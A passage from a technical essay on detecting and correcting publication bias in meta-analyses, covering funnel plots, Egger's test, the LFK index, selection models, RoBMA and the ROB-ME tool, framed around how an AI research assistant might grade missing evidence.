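The arithmetic of some effect measures creates asymmetry too. Suppose a trial has 100 patients per group, and 20 die in the control group. If 20 treated patients also die, the log odds ratio is 0 and its standard error is 0.35. If only 5 die, the log odds ratio is −1.56 and the standard error is 0.52. The trial is the same size in both cases, but the larger effect puts it lower on the plot and further to the left.

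Standardised mean differences have the same problem. *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* (2017), a simulation study by Zwetsloot and colleagues, found that it causes tests to give positive results for bias too often. Data for five pain studies on Quantargo, a site that hosts documentation for R packages, show how large the distortion can be. The effects range from 0 to −4.27, and the study with the largest effect has twice the standard error of the study with no effect (0.40 against 0.20). By the usual formula for two equal groups, these studies had about 83 and 100 participants respectively, so almost all of the difference in standard error comes from the effect itself.

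And asymmetry can arise by chance, especially when there are few dots.

Egger and colleagues argued that asymmetry matters whatever its cause, since all the causes except chance bias the pooled estimate. That is a good reason to lower a rating of the certainty of evidence. But a missing-evidence grade covers only the risk that missing evidence changes the conclusion, so the cause matters a great deal. If the asymmetry comes from weak methods in the small trials, that is a reason to distrust the conclusion, but finding more trials wouldn't necessarily change it.

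### The ten-study rule

Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, because the test then has too little power to distinguish real asymmetry from chance. A test with low power is more likely to miss bias, and its positive results are also less trustworthy, because true positives become rarer while false positives stay as common.

In simulations reported in *Examining and Interpreting Doi Plot Asymmetry in Meta‐Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Furuya‐Kanamori, Rousou and colleagues, 2025), Egger's test on five small studies detected mild publication bias 15% of the time and raised a false alarm 9% of the time. If half of all meta-analyses had such bias, 62% of those the test flagged would be biased, hardly better than the 50% expected without testing. With fifty studies, 89% of those flagged would be biased.

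Ten studies is a minimum, and Sterne and colleagues think many more may be needed when results vary a lot between studies. Lau and colleagues say that 30 or more are generally needed, and that even 60 are too few if the true odds ratio is 0.67. Few meta-analyses include that many. Furuya‐Kanamori and colleagues cite a count of 47,481 Cochrane meta-analyses with at least three studies, in which the median was five.

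Under the 2011 recommendations, reviewers should also not run the test if the studies are all of similar size, because there are no small and large studies to compare. They should choose a test in advance and report every test they run. For odds ratios, they should use one of several later tests that reduce the built-in link between the odds ratio and its standard error. Publication bias is an unlikely explanation for an asymmetric plot if the small studies show less benefit than the large ones, or if no study is significant.

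Reviewers follow this advice unevenly. *Efficacy of silver modified atraumatic restorative treatment (SMART) versus atraumatic restorative treatment*, a recent dental review of six studies, noted some asymmetry and declined to run a formal test. *Which exercise strategies improve postpartum depression?* acknowledged having few trials, described Egger's test as suited to small meta-analyses, and took p = 0.79 to mean that publication bias was unlikely. Published reviews used to train an AI assistant will include many examples of both approaches.

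### How well people read the plots

In 2005, Norma Terrin and colleagues tested whether medical researchers could detect publication bias from funnel plots. They simulated meta-analyses with and without the bias, drew plots of ten studies each and asked 41 researchers, some of them experienced reviewers, which plots were affected. The researchers were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Plots in medicine typically include ten studies or fewer, so the result applies to most of them, but it doesn't show that people would do as badly with fifty studies.

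Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, replaced the human readers with two statistics designed to imitate visual judgement. Like the human readers, the statistics raised many false alarms and missed much of the bias unless there were very many studies.

Lau, Terrin and colleagues also looked at how reviewers used the plots. Of 47 reviews with pooled results in the BMJ between 2003 and 2005, 20 mentioned funnel plots, always as a test for publication bias. In 14 of the 20, the reviewers accepted the results without question. The reviewers had applied the plots or tests to 34 meta-analyses, only five of which had at least ten studies and no significant variation between those studies. One review of the drug metformin reported that the plot implied publication bias, then concluded in its discussion that there was no evidence of major publication bias.

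Their deeper complaint was that nobody had validated any of these tests against a record of which studies were missing. The FDA files now provide such a record for some drugs, but most of the evidence on the tests' accuracy still comes from simulations, where the researcher decides how studies go missing.

### The LFK index

The ten-study rule excludes most meta-analyses from testing, so a method that worked with five studies would be very useful. In 2018 Furuya-Kanamori, Barendregt and Doi proposed the LFK index for this purpose. It uses a different graph, the Doi plot, which has the most precise study at its tip and the others descending on either side. The index measures the difference in area between the two sides. Zero means perfect symmetry. The developers call values beyond 1 in either direction minor asymmetry and values beyond 2 major asymmetry.

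In 2024 Schwarzer, Rücker and Semaca reported simulations in which the index performed poorly. They argued that its cut-offs had no justification and that its false-alarm rate depended heavily on the number and size of the studies. The index detected more bias than older tests only when it also raised more false alarms. When they allowed the older tests the same false-alarm rate, those tests did as well or better.

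In the latest exchange, a reply from August 2025, the index's developers, Furuya‐Kanamori and colleagues, argue that it measures the amount of asymmetry and is not a significance test, so it has no critical value to justify. They also found that the supposedly large studies in the 2024 simulations were nearly all of similar size, which left little asymmetry for any method to detect. They corrected this flaw, removed all real differences between studies, and reran the comparison. The table gives their results for small studies.

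| Studies | False alarms, LFK | False alarms, Egger | Mild bias found, LFK | Mild bias found, Egger | Moderate bias found, LFK | Moderate bias found, Egger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 9% | 58% | 15% | 72% | 27% |
| 10 | 29% | 10% | 64% | 24% | 83% | 54% |
| 20 | 16% | 9% | 71% | 44% | 93% | 81% |
| 50 | 6% | 9% | 80% | 79% | 99% | 99% |

Furuya‐Kanamori and colleagues conclude that reviewers should switch to the index. Their own figures fit the critics' account better.

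With five studies, the index detects bias far more often than Egger's test but raises nearly four times as many false alarms. For mild bias, an alarm from either method is about 1.6 or 1.7 times as likely in a biased meta-analysis as in an unbiased one, so it is weak evidence of bias. For moderate bias, an alarm from Egger's test is stronger evidence than one from the index, with a ratio of 2.9 compared with 2.1. With fifty studies, the two methods perform almost identically.

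The true false-alarm rate is probably higher than the rate in the table. The simulation counted only index values below −1, the direction of the simulated bias. Without bias, values above 1 should be about as common, so a reviewer who applied the published cut-offs in both directions would see asymmetry in roughly two thirds of unbiased five-study meta-analyses. The developers write that chance and systematic error overlap considerably until the index passes 3. Anyone who uses a cut-off to declare a plot asymmetric is using the index as a test, even though it is fair to call the index itself a measure.

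The simulation also leaves out real differences between studies, which makes it an easier case than most reviews. When those differences are large, *What asymmetry test to use?*, a reply from the critics' side on an R mailing list, recommends the Thompson-Sharp test, a version of Egger's test that allows for them.

Reviewers who check for funnel plot asymmetry in several ways can get conflicting results. *Supraclavicular Foramina in Dry Clavicles*, a review of how often collarbones have a certain small hole, reported minor asymmetry on the LFK index (1.22) and visible asymmetry in the funnel plot, but non-significant results from Egger's test and another standard test. The review called the evidence suggestive but not definitive. An assistant that ran all four checks but reported only one could argue for or against asymmetry, depending on which one it reported.

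### What an assistant can infer from a plot

Defenders of the funnel plot claim less for it than its critics sometimes imply. Sterne and colleagues present it as a way to look for small-study effects, of which missing studies are one possible cause, and want reviewers to weigh it alongside conflicts of interest, trial registration and what they know about the treatment. Lau, Ioannidis and Terrin co-wrote those recommendations five years after attacking the plot, so the two sides disagree less than it may appear. The plot can also help check data entry. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part I* (2025), a software tutorial, recommends it for spotting errors such as a standard error mistaken for a standard deviation. An AI assistant that extracts hundreds of numbers should probably draw a funnel plot for that reason alone.

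If a plot of ten or more studies of varied sizes is asymmetric, the assistant can report that small studies show larger effects than large ones. It should raise its missing-evidence grade somewhat if the gap in the plot is in the non-significant area, and more if a trial register lists unpublished studies. It should also check whether the conclusion holds in the largest studies alone. If it does, missing small studies threaten it much less. Sterne and colleagues suggest a similar check, comparing the fixed-effect estimate with the random-effects estimate, which gives small studies more weight.

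A symmetric funnel plot is weak evidence against bias. On the simulated figures for ten small studies, a non-significant Egger's test would lower a 50% probability of mild bias only to about 46%. Bias can go undetected even when there are many studies. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, simulated 300 studies and deleted 118 of them, about half of those with non-significant or negative results. The pooled effect rose from 0.30 to 0.36, but the plot showed no clear asymmetry and Egger's test gave p = 0.21. The deleted studies were of many sizes, so removing them left no obvious gap in the plot.

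Bartoš and Schimmack also reanalysed 37 real trials of whether comparing people with their peers changes their behaviour. The original reviewers had found an effect of 0.17 and thought publication bias unlikely, with p = 0.64 on Egger's test. But suspiciously few results were negative, and when Bartoš and Schimmack used a set of models that allowed for the suppression of negative results, they estimated the effect at −0.01. That estimate depends on the models, because nobody has recovered the missing trials, if they exist. Studies that an AI assistant couldn't open may be even harder to detect with a funnel plot, because if access is unrelated to a study's size or result, losing half the literature would leave the plot symmetric.

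With only five studies, the assistant shouldn't draw any conclusion about missing evidence from the plot's shape. Egger's test on the five pain studies gives p = 0.09, which counts as asymmetry at the threshold Egger and colleagues used but not at the more common 0.05. The studies' standard errors were also distorted. Egger and colleagues wrote of meta-analyses that consist only of small trials, "There is no statistical solution in this situation." The assistant would do better to search trial registers for studies that should be on the plot.

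## Calculating how much missing evidence would change a conclusion

A register search may find completed trials with unreported results. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether these results would notably change the pooled estimate, given their likely weight and direction. If the register lists the number and size of the trials, an assistant can do much of this assessment with the inverse-variance formula.

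### Two missing trials

Suppose the published trials of a treatment have 400 participants in total and give a standardised mean difference of 0.30 in the treatment's favour, with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval then runs from 0.10 to 0.50. A register lists two more completed trials without results. Together they also have 400 participants, so they would carry about half the weight in a full meta-analysis.

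If the missing trials average 0, the pooled effect is 0.15, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.29. The benefit stays statistically significant even though half of the evidence shows no effect, because the extra participants reduce the standard error to 0.07. The interval reaches zero only if the missing trials average about −0.02 or less. But a reader who requires an effect of at least 0.20 would change their conclusion if the missing trials averaged less than 0.10, even if they still showed a small benefit.

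The general formula needs three quantities. P is the published estimate, T is the value the pooled estimate has to stay above, and s is the share of the total weight that the missing trials would carry (roughly their share of all participants). If the missing trials average M, the pooled estimate is (1 − s) × P + s × M. This equals T when

M = P − (P − T) ÷ s

This value of M is the break-even point. In the example it is 0.30 − 0.10 ÷ 0.5, or 0.10. The interval reaches zero when T is 1.96 times the new standard error, which is the published standard error multiplied by √(1 − s). In the example, T is then about 0.139 and the break-even point is about −0.02. For ratios, the same arithmetic works on the log scale.

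These figures would change in a random-effects model, where disagreement between the published and missing trials widens the interval. If each half of the evidence were a single trial, a common random-effects method would turn the interval of 0.01 to 0.29 into −0.14 to 0.44 and raise the break-even point for significance from −0.02 to about 0.10. An assistant that gives a break-even point should therefore state which model it used.

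### A grade for each conclusion

The chance that the missing trials average less than the break-even point depends mostly on why they are missing. The table shows this chance for three conclusions, under three assumptions about what average to expect.

| Conclusion | Changes if the missing trials average less than | Chance if we expect 0.30 | Chance if we expect 0.15 | Chance if we expect 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
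| The effect is at least 0.20 | 0.10 | 8% | 36% | 76% |
| The interval excludes zero | −0.02 | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| The treatment helps on average | −0.30 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

An expected average of 0.30 suits trials that are missing for reasons unrelated to their results, such as papers on a website that blocks the assistant. An expected average of 0.15 is half the published effect, which is about the ratio between the effects in unpublished and published antipsychotic trials. An expected average of zero is pessimistic. All the percentages allow for a standard error of 0.10 in the missing trials' results and another 0.10 for error in the expected average, which combine to 0.14. The second 0.10 is an assumption, and a larger value would bring every percentage closer to 50%.

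A missing-evidence grade should therefore apply to a specific conclusion and threshold, not to a whole literature. In the middle column, the same two trials pose a 36% risk to one conclusion, an 11% risk to another and almost none to the third. If an assistant rated the whole literature "moderate risk", readers with different thresholds would get the same warning for very different risks. ROB-ME partly avoids this problem by rating each meta-analysis result separately, but one result can support all three conclusions.

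The break-even points are more reliable than the percentages because they don't require guessing what the missing trials found. A reader who knows the field can judge how plausible "less than 0.10" is.

This calculation can't be done if the number of missing studies is unknown, because s is then unknown too. If the missing trials would carry a tenth of the weight, they would have to average −0.70 to bring the pooled effect down to 0.20. If they would carry three quarters of it, any average below about 0.17 would be enough. So an assistant can't tell from the formula whether the published 0.30 is very robust or very fragile. Statisticians have proposed several ways to deal with this problem.

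### The fail-safe number

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal turned the problem around. He assumed that the missing studies had null results and asked how many of them it would take to make the combined result non-significant. His method divides each study's estimate by its standard error to get a z-score, adds up the z-scores and divides by the square root of the number of studies, k. Hidden studies with z-scores averaging zero would leave the sum unchanged but increase the number of studies. The combined score falls to 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold, when the number of hidden studies is

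N = (Σzᵢ)² ÷ 1.645² − k

Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to be a problem if the fail-safe number, N, was above 5k + 10, where k is the number of studies in the meta-analysis. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014) wrote in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* that many fields still treated the fail-safe number as the gold standard. In the reviews of practice they cite, it was the second most common check for publication bias in both psychology and ecology, after the funnel plot.

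For the six coffee trials, the fail-safe number is 7, far below Rosenthal's threshold of 40, so the method does at least give a warning. But 7 is too high, because one missing trial, Amore-Coffea, was enough to remove significance when its result pointed the other way.

That error is the main reason the method fell out of favour. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, pointed out that if there is no true effect and journals take the significant positive results, the remaining studies must average slightly below zero. He gave an example of 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, in which journals publish only the 50 with z-scores above 1.645. The published studies look like overwhelming evidence, with a combined p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Rosenthal's formula gives about 78 hidden studies for every published one, while the true figure is 19. A reader who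 thought 78 implausible would wrongly conclude that the effect was real.

The fail-safe number also concerns only statistical significance, so it can be large even when the effect is too small to matter. Later versions fixed some of the flaws. Orwin's uses the size of the effect, and the one in *The file-drawer problem revisited* accounts for each study's weight. We can get a similar number by solving the break-even formula for the amount of missing evidence. In the two-trial example, 200 missing participants with an average effect of zero would lower the estimate to 0.20, but that average is still an assumption.

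### Inferring the missing results

Other methods use the pattern of published results to estimate what is missing. Trim and fill, which Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie published in 2000, assumes that a complete funnel plot would be symmetric. It removes the most extreme studies from the side with more studies, recalculates the centre from the rest and repeats until the plot is symmetric. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each one and pools them all. This produces a count of missing studies and an adjusted estimate. The count is only the number of studies needed for symmetry, so if small trials differ from large ones for a reason other than missing evidence, the method adds studies that never existed.

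PET-PEESE uses regression instead. PET (precision-effect test) fits the same line as Egger's test but uses the other coefficient, the predicted effect at a standard error of zero. PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error) replaces the standard error with its square, which gives a better approximation when the true effect is not zero. The usual rule is to run PET first and switch to PEESE if PET's estimate differs from zero at the 10% level.

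The six coffee trials give a risk ratio of 1.58 before correction, and PET lowers it to 1.10, with an interval from about 0.4 to 2.9. The ratio from all seven trials was 1.38, so PET corrects too far, and its interval is too wide to be useful. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, warn that PET-PEESE is especially unreliable when there are ten or fewer studies, when the studies differ greatly, or when all of them are small for the effect they are meant to detect.

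Selection models describe the publication process directly. They have two parts, a distribution of results before selection and a weight function, which gives the relative chance of publication for each range of p-values. The probability of seeing a published result y is proportional to

w(p) × f(y)

where f is the distribution before selection and w is the weight for that result's p-value. Suppose that, given the effect and the sizes of the studies, 60% of studies should be non-significant, but only 20% of the published ones are. Of every 100 studies, journals would then have published all 40 significant ones and 10 of the 60 others, so the weight for non-significant results is one sixth. In practice the 60% depends on the effect that the analyst wants to estimate, so the software fits the effect and the weights together.

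Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur (2022), in *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*, applied a selection model to a meta-analysis of how people perform when working with someone of the same or another race. The original estimate was a correlation of 0.07 (interval 0.02 to 0.12) in favour of same-race pairs, and Egger's test had found little asymmetry. The selection model gave non-significant results a weight of 0.19 and reduced the correlation to 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.09). Because the new interval includes zero, a conclusion based on statistical significance would change, but the conclusion of a reader who already considered 0.07 negligible would hardly change.

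Selection models can also avoid some false alarms. Maier and colleagues cite a test on 28 sets of registered replications, which should have little or no publication bias. Egger's test found evidence of publication bias in nine sets, while selection models found it in none.

Selection models need enough studies in each range of p-values, and the simplest versions assume that publication depends only on the range. In the Copas model, which *Copas-Heckman-Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare-Event Meta-Analysis* extends, the chance of publication depends instead on the standard error, and a separate correlation links publication to the result. If there are too few studies to estimate the weights, an analyst can choose them in advance and see how the result changes. *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* recommends this as a sensitivity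 analysis but notes that it does not produce a single best estimate.

An AI assistant would usually have to fit selection models itself. Maier and colleagues checked 75 meta-analyses in three leading medical journals and found that 55% did not assess publication bias and none used a selection model.

### Averaging over rival models

The methods can disagree badly on the same data. Psychologists have run many experiments on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) reports that PET estimates the effect at close to zero, while a selection model estimates it at 0.33. An assistant using a threshold of 0.20 could put the effect above or below it by choosing its method.

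Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) is meant to remove that choice. The 2022 version fits 36 models, which differ in whether they include a real effect, real differences between studies, and various kinds of publication bias. Models without publication bias start with half of the total probability, and selection models and PET-PEESE models share the other half. Each model then gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the data, and the final estimate is an average over all 36, weighted by these updated probabilities.

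Bartoš and colleagues demonstrate the method on nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported in 2011 that people could sense future events. An earlier version of RoBMA, with only two selection models, gave strong evidence for the effect. Its Bayes factor was 98, meaning that models with an effect predicted the data 98 times better than models without one. Adding four selection models in which positive results are more likely to be published cut the Bayes factor to 1.9. Adding the PET and PEESE models as well cut it to 0.48, with an estimated effect of 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.21).

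Averaging protects only against errors that at least one of the models can represent. RoBMA starts by giving equal probability to models with and without an effect, so a Bayes factor of 0.48 leaves about a one-in-three chance that people can see the future. Nearly all of that probability comes from the prior, so an assistant that reported it as a finding would mislead readers.

### Checks against known answers

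The best way to check a correction for missing evidence is to apply it to published results and compare the outcome with the full record. Santiago Moreno and colleagues did this in 2009, applying regression adjustment to the journal versions of the antidepressant trials and comparing the results with the FDA's data. Bartoš and colleagues cite the study as a case where this kind of adjustment did well. However, it covers only one body of evidence, which at 74 trials is far larger than most.

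Psychology offers a broader but less direct check. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (2020), Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson matched 15 meta-analyses with large replications of the same effects. Many laboratories had planned these replications in advance and reported them regardless of the outcome. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those in the replications, and 12 of the 15 pairs differed significantly. Three methods of correcting the meta-analyses for publication bias did not improve the results much.

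Bartoš and colleagues reran the comparison with more methods. The replications had found a significant effect in eight cases and no significant effect in the other seven. Trim and fill gave no answer in one of those seven.

| Method | Estimate divided by replication | Typical error (root mean square) | Found an effect where the replication did not | Missed an effect the replication found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
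| No correction (random effects) | 2.59 | 0.310 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Trim and fill | 2.32 | 0.259 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Selection model (three-parameter) | 2.19 | 0.245 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.256 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| RoBMA | 1.16 | 0.164 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 8 |

PET-PEESE removed most of the average inflation, but its typical error was about the same as that of trim and fill, and it missed half of the effects that replicated. An error of 0.26 is large enough to move an estimate of 0.30 below a threshold of 0.20. RoBMA looks best, but its developers ran the test, and it avoided mistakes partly by staying undecided in 12 of the 15 cases. In the other three it found an effect, wrongly in one. That caution may be right, but it gives readers little to act on.

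Simulations can cover far more cases, and their designers know the true effect. In the most influential ones, Evan Carter and colleagues (2019) compared many methods under different amounts of publication bias and questionable research practice. According to R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, when publication bias was present but the true effect was zero, uncorrected random-effects meta-analysis and trim and fill both had false-positive rates approaching 100%. When there was no publication bias, the uncorrected analysis did better than all the corrections.

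Developers usually test new methods on simulations they designed themselves. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) proposes separating method development from simulation design, and presents a prototype that runs the main correction methods on four existing sets of simulations. For every method except RoBMA, a significant corrected effect was nearly as likely when there was no true effect as when there was one. Bartoš is also RoBMA's lead developer, though the data and code are public. Non-significant results were more informative, so losing significance after correction is a good reason to doubt a benefit, while staying significant is fairly weak evidence for it.

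*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) has more encouraging results. In its 81 simulated scenarios, correcting for publication bias kept the share of forecasts that were too high below 55%, where an unbiased method would give 50%. The corrected intervals also contained the replication result more often, and for the most accurate model this was because they had shifted, not widened. But the corrected and uncorrected forecasts were identical when there was no bias, which suggests that the correction used the true strength of selection, which a reviewer never has.

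### Assuming the worst

When corrected meta-analyses disagree with replications, the corrections may not be at fault. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) object that Kvarven's team assumed publication bias caused the gap and then blamed the corrections for not closing it. The effects themselves may differ between the meta-analyses and the replications. In one of the paper's examples, a first replication found an effect of 0.17, while a later one that removed small differences from the original experiment found 0.71.

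To test the point, they used a sensitivity analysis developed by Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele. It divides the studies into affirmative ones, which are significant in the expected direction, and all the others. If affirmative studies were five times as likely to be published, giving each of the others five times its normal weight would undo the bias. In the worst case, affirmative studies are infinitely more likely to be published, so the analyst discards them and pools the rest. The method doesn't estimate how much publication bias there is, require many studies, or assume a particular distribution of effects.

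Lewis and colleagues could apply this to 13 of the 15 meta-analyses. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 in the worst case. In eight of the 13, the worst-case estimate was still larger than the replication's, and in 12 it was still above zero. So publication bias of this kind can't explain the whole gap between the meta-analyses and the replications. A missing-evidence grade based on a correction tuned to match replications would therefore count other differences as missing evidence. Some literatures show no gap. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* found that a meta-analysis and a large replication agreed about how much babies prefer the way adults talk to babies over the way adults talk to each other.

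The same approach can show how strong publication bias would have to be to change a particular conclusion. Suppose the published effect of 0.30 in the earlier example combines affirmative trials averaging 0.45 and other trials averaging 0.15, with equal weight. Giving the second group five times its weight lowers the pooled effect to 0.20. A reader whose threshold is 0.20 can then consider whether a fivefold preference for positive results is plausible in the field. If the threshold is 0.10, no preference is strong enough to change the conclusion, because the worst-case estimate is 0.15.

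"Worst case" is a slight exaggeration, since the method assumes that the published non-affirmative studies are typical of all such studies. None of the six coffee trials is affirmative, so the worst-case and ordinary estimates are both 1.58. If someone had withheld Amore-Coffea because it found fewer headaches with caffeine, the method would not detect this. Other researchers are working on limits that hold more widely, as in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025).

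Reviewers already use sensitivity analyses to check whether findings are robust to influential decisions, as Deeks and colleagues advise, so an assistant that reported one would be following established practice. For known missing studies, it should give the break-even point for the reader's threshold, and it can add a probability if it states the average result it expects from the missing trials. It can do the same for papers it found but couldn't open, often with a higher expected average.

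When studies may be missing, an AI research assistant should report how strong publication bias would have to be to change the conclusion, and whether the conclusion would hold in the worst case. With a few dozen studies, it can also run a selection model and robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) and report both results. I would not let it turn those results into a single percentage risk that the conclusion would change, because nobody has shown that such percentages match how often conclusions do change.

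## Structured ratings by human reviewers and how far they agree

Before anyone can do the calculations in the previous section, someone has to decide which results are missing and why. Reviewers make those decisions by judgement, and since 2023 they have been able to structure them with the ROB-ME tool (Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence). Its ratings are the closest human equivalent of a missing-evidence grade, so it matters whether two teams rating the same meta-analysis agree.

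Page and colleagues developed the tool because older methods covered only part of the problem. Some dealt with unpublished studies and others with unreported results. Most helped reviewers decide whether investigators had withheld something, but not whether the omission mattered. For example, reviewers using Cochrane's original tool for rating trials marked many trials as high risk for selective reporting but seldom mentioned that risk when they pooled the trials.

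### The four steps

In the first step, taken while planning the review, reviewers pick the meta-analyses that matter most for decisions and define which patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes and kinds of result belong in each. These definitions determine which results can be missing. Suppose a trial measured depression on three scales and reported only one. The reviewers have a result to pool if they accept any of the scales, but the trial's result is missing if they accept only one of the two unreported scales.

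In the second step, reviewers make a matrix with a row for each eligible study and a column for each meta-analysis. The row for the shoulder-injection trial described earlier would show a result for strength and gaps for pain and function. Reviewers fill in the matrix by comparing what each team planned to measure, according to its register entry, protocol or analysis plan, with everything it has reported. A result that investigators send by email counts as available. If there is no plan, reviewers can compare an article's methods section with its results section, or ask what any trial in the field would have measured. For example, experts have recommended since 1994 that all rheumatoid arthritis trials record swollen joints, so a 2015 article that doesn't mention them probably has a gap.

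Third, reviewers consider whether they missed any eligible studies. *Introducing ROB-ME*, a set of training slides by Page, Higgins and Sterne (2024), lists three reasons for more concern: researchers in the field don't routinely register their studies, the reviewers searched no registers, or the search could retrieve only studies that mentioned a particular outcome. Such a search could miss a study whose investigators left the outcome out of their report because the result was disappointing. There is less concern if the review includes only studies registered before their results were known, though results can still be missing from those studies, according to Cochrane's training slides.

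The last step is to answer eight questions about each meta-analysis.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Known studies | Does any study lack a usable result, probably because of what the result was? |
| Known studies | If so, would including it probably change the pooled estimate notably? |
| Known studies | Is it unclear for any study whether the investigators produced a result? |
| Known studies | If so, would including such results probably change the pooled estimate notably? |
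| Unidentified studies | Do circumstances suggest that studies escaped the search because of their results? |
| Unidentified studies | If so, did those studies probably have results for this outcome? |
| Unidentified studies | Does the pattern of results suggest that systematically different ones are missing? |
| Unidentified studies | Do sensitivity analyses suggest that missing results biased the pooled estimate? |

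The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", "no information" and "not applicable". "Yes" always means more risk. Reviewers use the "probably" answers when they lack firm evidence, but these affect the rating in the same way as a plain "yes" or "no". At least two people should do the assessment independently and then agree on a single set of answers.

### Suspicious and innocent gaps

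The answers about known studies depend on why a result is missing, and Page and colleagues give examples of both kinds of reason. It is reasonable to suspect selective non-reporting if investigators planned to measure an outcome and then never mention it, or if they give full figures for significant outcomes and only "not significant" for the rest. Another warning sign is a missing outcome that belongs with a reported one. For example, a team that reports deaths from heart disease but not deaths from all causes must have known about both. Investigators may also merge outcomes they had planned to report separately, such as heart attack and stroke, into a combined outcome that is significant. They may also report that 10 of 100 participants had side effects without saying how many were in each group.

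Results can be missing for innocent reasons. The protocol may never have included the outcome, the instrument may not have been available where the trial took place, or somebody may have forgotten to upload an appendix. Investigators may also report a median because their data were skewed, which leaves reviewers without the mean they need for pooling.

The two lists can overlap in practice. Investigators may report a result in a form that reviewers can't pool for a suspicious reason, such as hiding something, or an innocent one, such as skewed data, and the article may look much the same either way. Reviewers often have to infer the motive, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

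### From answers to a rating

An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating, which reviewers can override. "Low risk" means missing evidence is unlikely to have biased the pooled estimate, and "high risk" means it probably has. "Some concerns" means reviewers are too unsure how much evidence is missing, or how much it matters, to choose either.

Answers to the questions about unidentified studies can alone justify a high-risk rating. In one case that Page and colleagues describe, reviewers find no sign of withheld results in the studies they know about, but the funnel plot seems to lack non-significant results, so the meta-analysis is at high risk. A low rating therefore requires reassuring answers about both known and unidentified studies.

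Their worked example is a meta-analysis of exercise before lung cancer surgery. Ten trials with 617 participants gave a risk ratio for complications of 0.58, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.75. Two more trials reported no result for complications. Every comparison they did report was significant, and one had listed complications in its protocol. Nobody had searched a trial register. The funnel plot was slightly asymmetric, with a gap in the non-significant area. The rating was "high risk".

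A reader can't tell from that rating whether the missing evidence could change the conclusion. If the two missing trials carried average weight and found no effect, inverse-variance pooling would give a risk ratio of 0.64, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.80, and exercise would still appear to prevent complications. The interval would reach 1 only if the two trials together showed that exercise nearly quadrupled the risk, though a smaller increase would be enough under a random-effects model. The calculation doesn't cover trials that nobody has identified, which are a more serious threat to the conclusion.

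The example also shows how loose some of the answers are. In the slides, the answer to whether the two missing trials would change the estimate notably is "probably yes", because unfavourable results could shift it. Whether a move from 0.58 to 0.64 is notable is debatable, and the paper on the tool gives no threshold. The answer on sensitivity analyses is "no" because nobody had run any, but it would also have been "no" if somebody had run several and found nothing wrong.

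### What the tool leaves out

ROB-ME does not cover results that investigators picked from several they had obtained, for instance by reporting only the one pain scale that showed a significant benefit. RoB 2 covers these in randomised trials, and ROBINS-I covers them in non-randomised studies. As a rule of thumb, Page and colleagues suggest using ROB-ME when reviewers have no result to pool, and the other tools when they have a result that may have been picked in this way.

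The rating also applies only to the pooled estimate. Page and colleagues acknowledge that suppressed results can also affect the width of the confidence interval, but the tool does not assess this. This is a limitation for readers who care about statistical significance, because adding recovered studies has sometimes changed whether a result was significant while hardly moving the estimate.

A more important gap for AI assistants is that the tool generally covers only evidence that is missing because of its results. That includes a null result published in a journal that no database indexes, but not usually a paper on a website that blocks automated requests.

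Page and colleagues expect the check on known studies to be the most laborious and most valuable part of the assessment. Reviewers have to find and compare several documents for every study, but they can calculate the effect of known gaps more easily than the effect of studies they haven't found. If a large share of the known studies have suspiciously missing results, the risk of bias is already high, and looking for signs of further studies will seldom change the rating. Much of the work is reading, which an AI assistant can do cheaply.

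### ORBIT, GRADE and ROB-MEN

The matrix and the examples of suspicious gaps build on ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials), an earlier approach from the project that produced the count of 2,486 trials mentioned at the start. ORBIT covers results missing from trials that reviewers have found. ROB-ME also covers unpublished studies and gives the whole meta-analysis one rating.

Reviewers and guideline panels use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high and evidence from non-randomised studies as low, and reviewers lower the rating if they find problems. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a series on a simplified version of the system, explains how to rate publication bias. Reviewers call it either "undetected", the usual verdict, which leaves the rating alone, or "strongly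 suspected", which lowers it. They should lower the rating if they know of unpublished studies large enough to substantially affect the result, and consider lowering it if the funnel plot is asymmetric, or if all the studies are small and most have industry sponsors. For example, one review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids found large benefits in 11 studies, all sponsored by industry and none with more than 234 participants.

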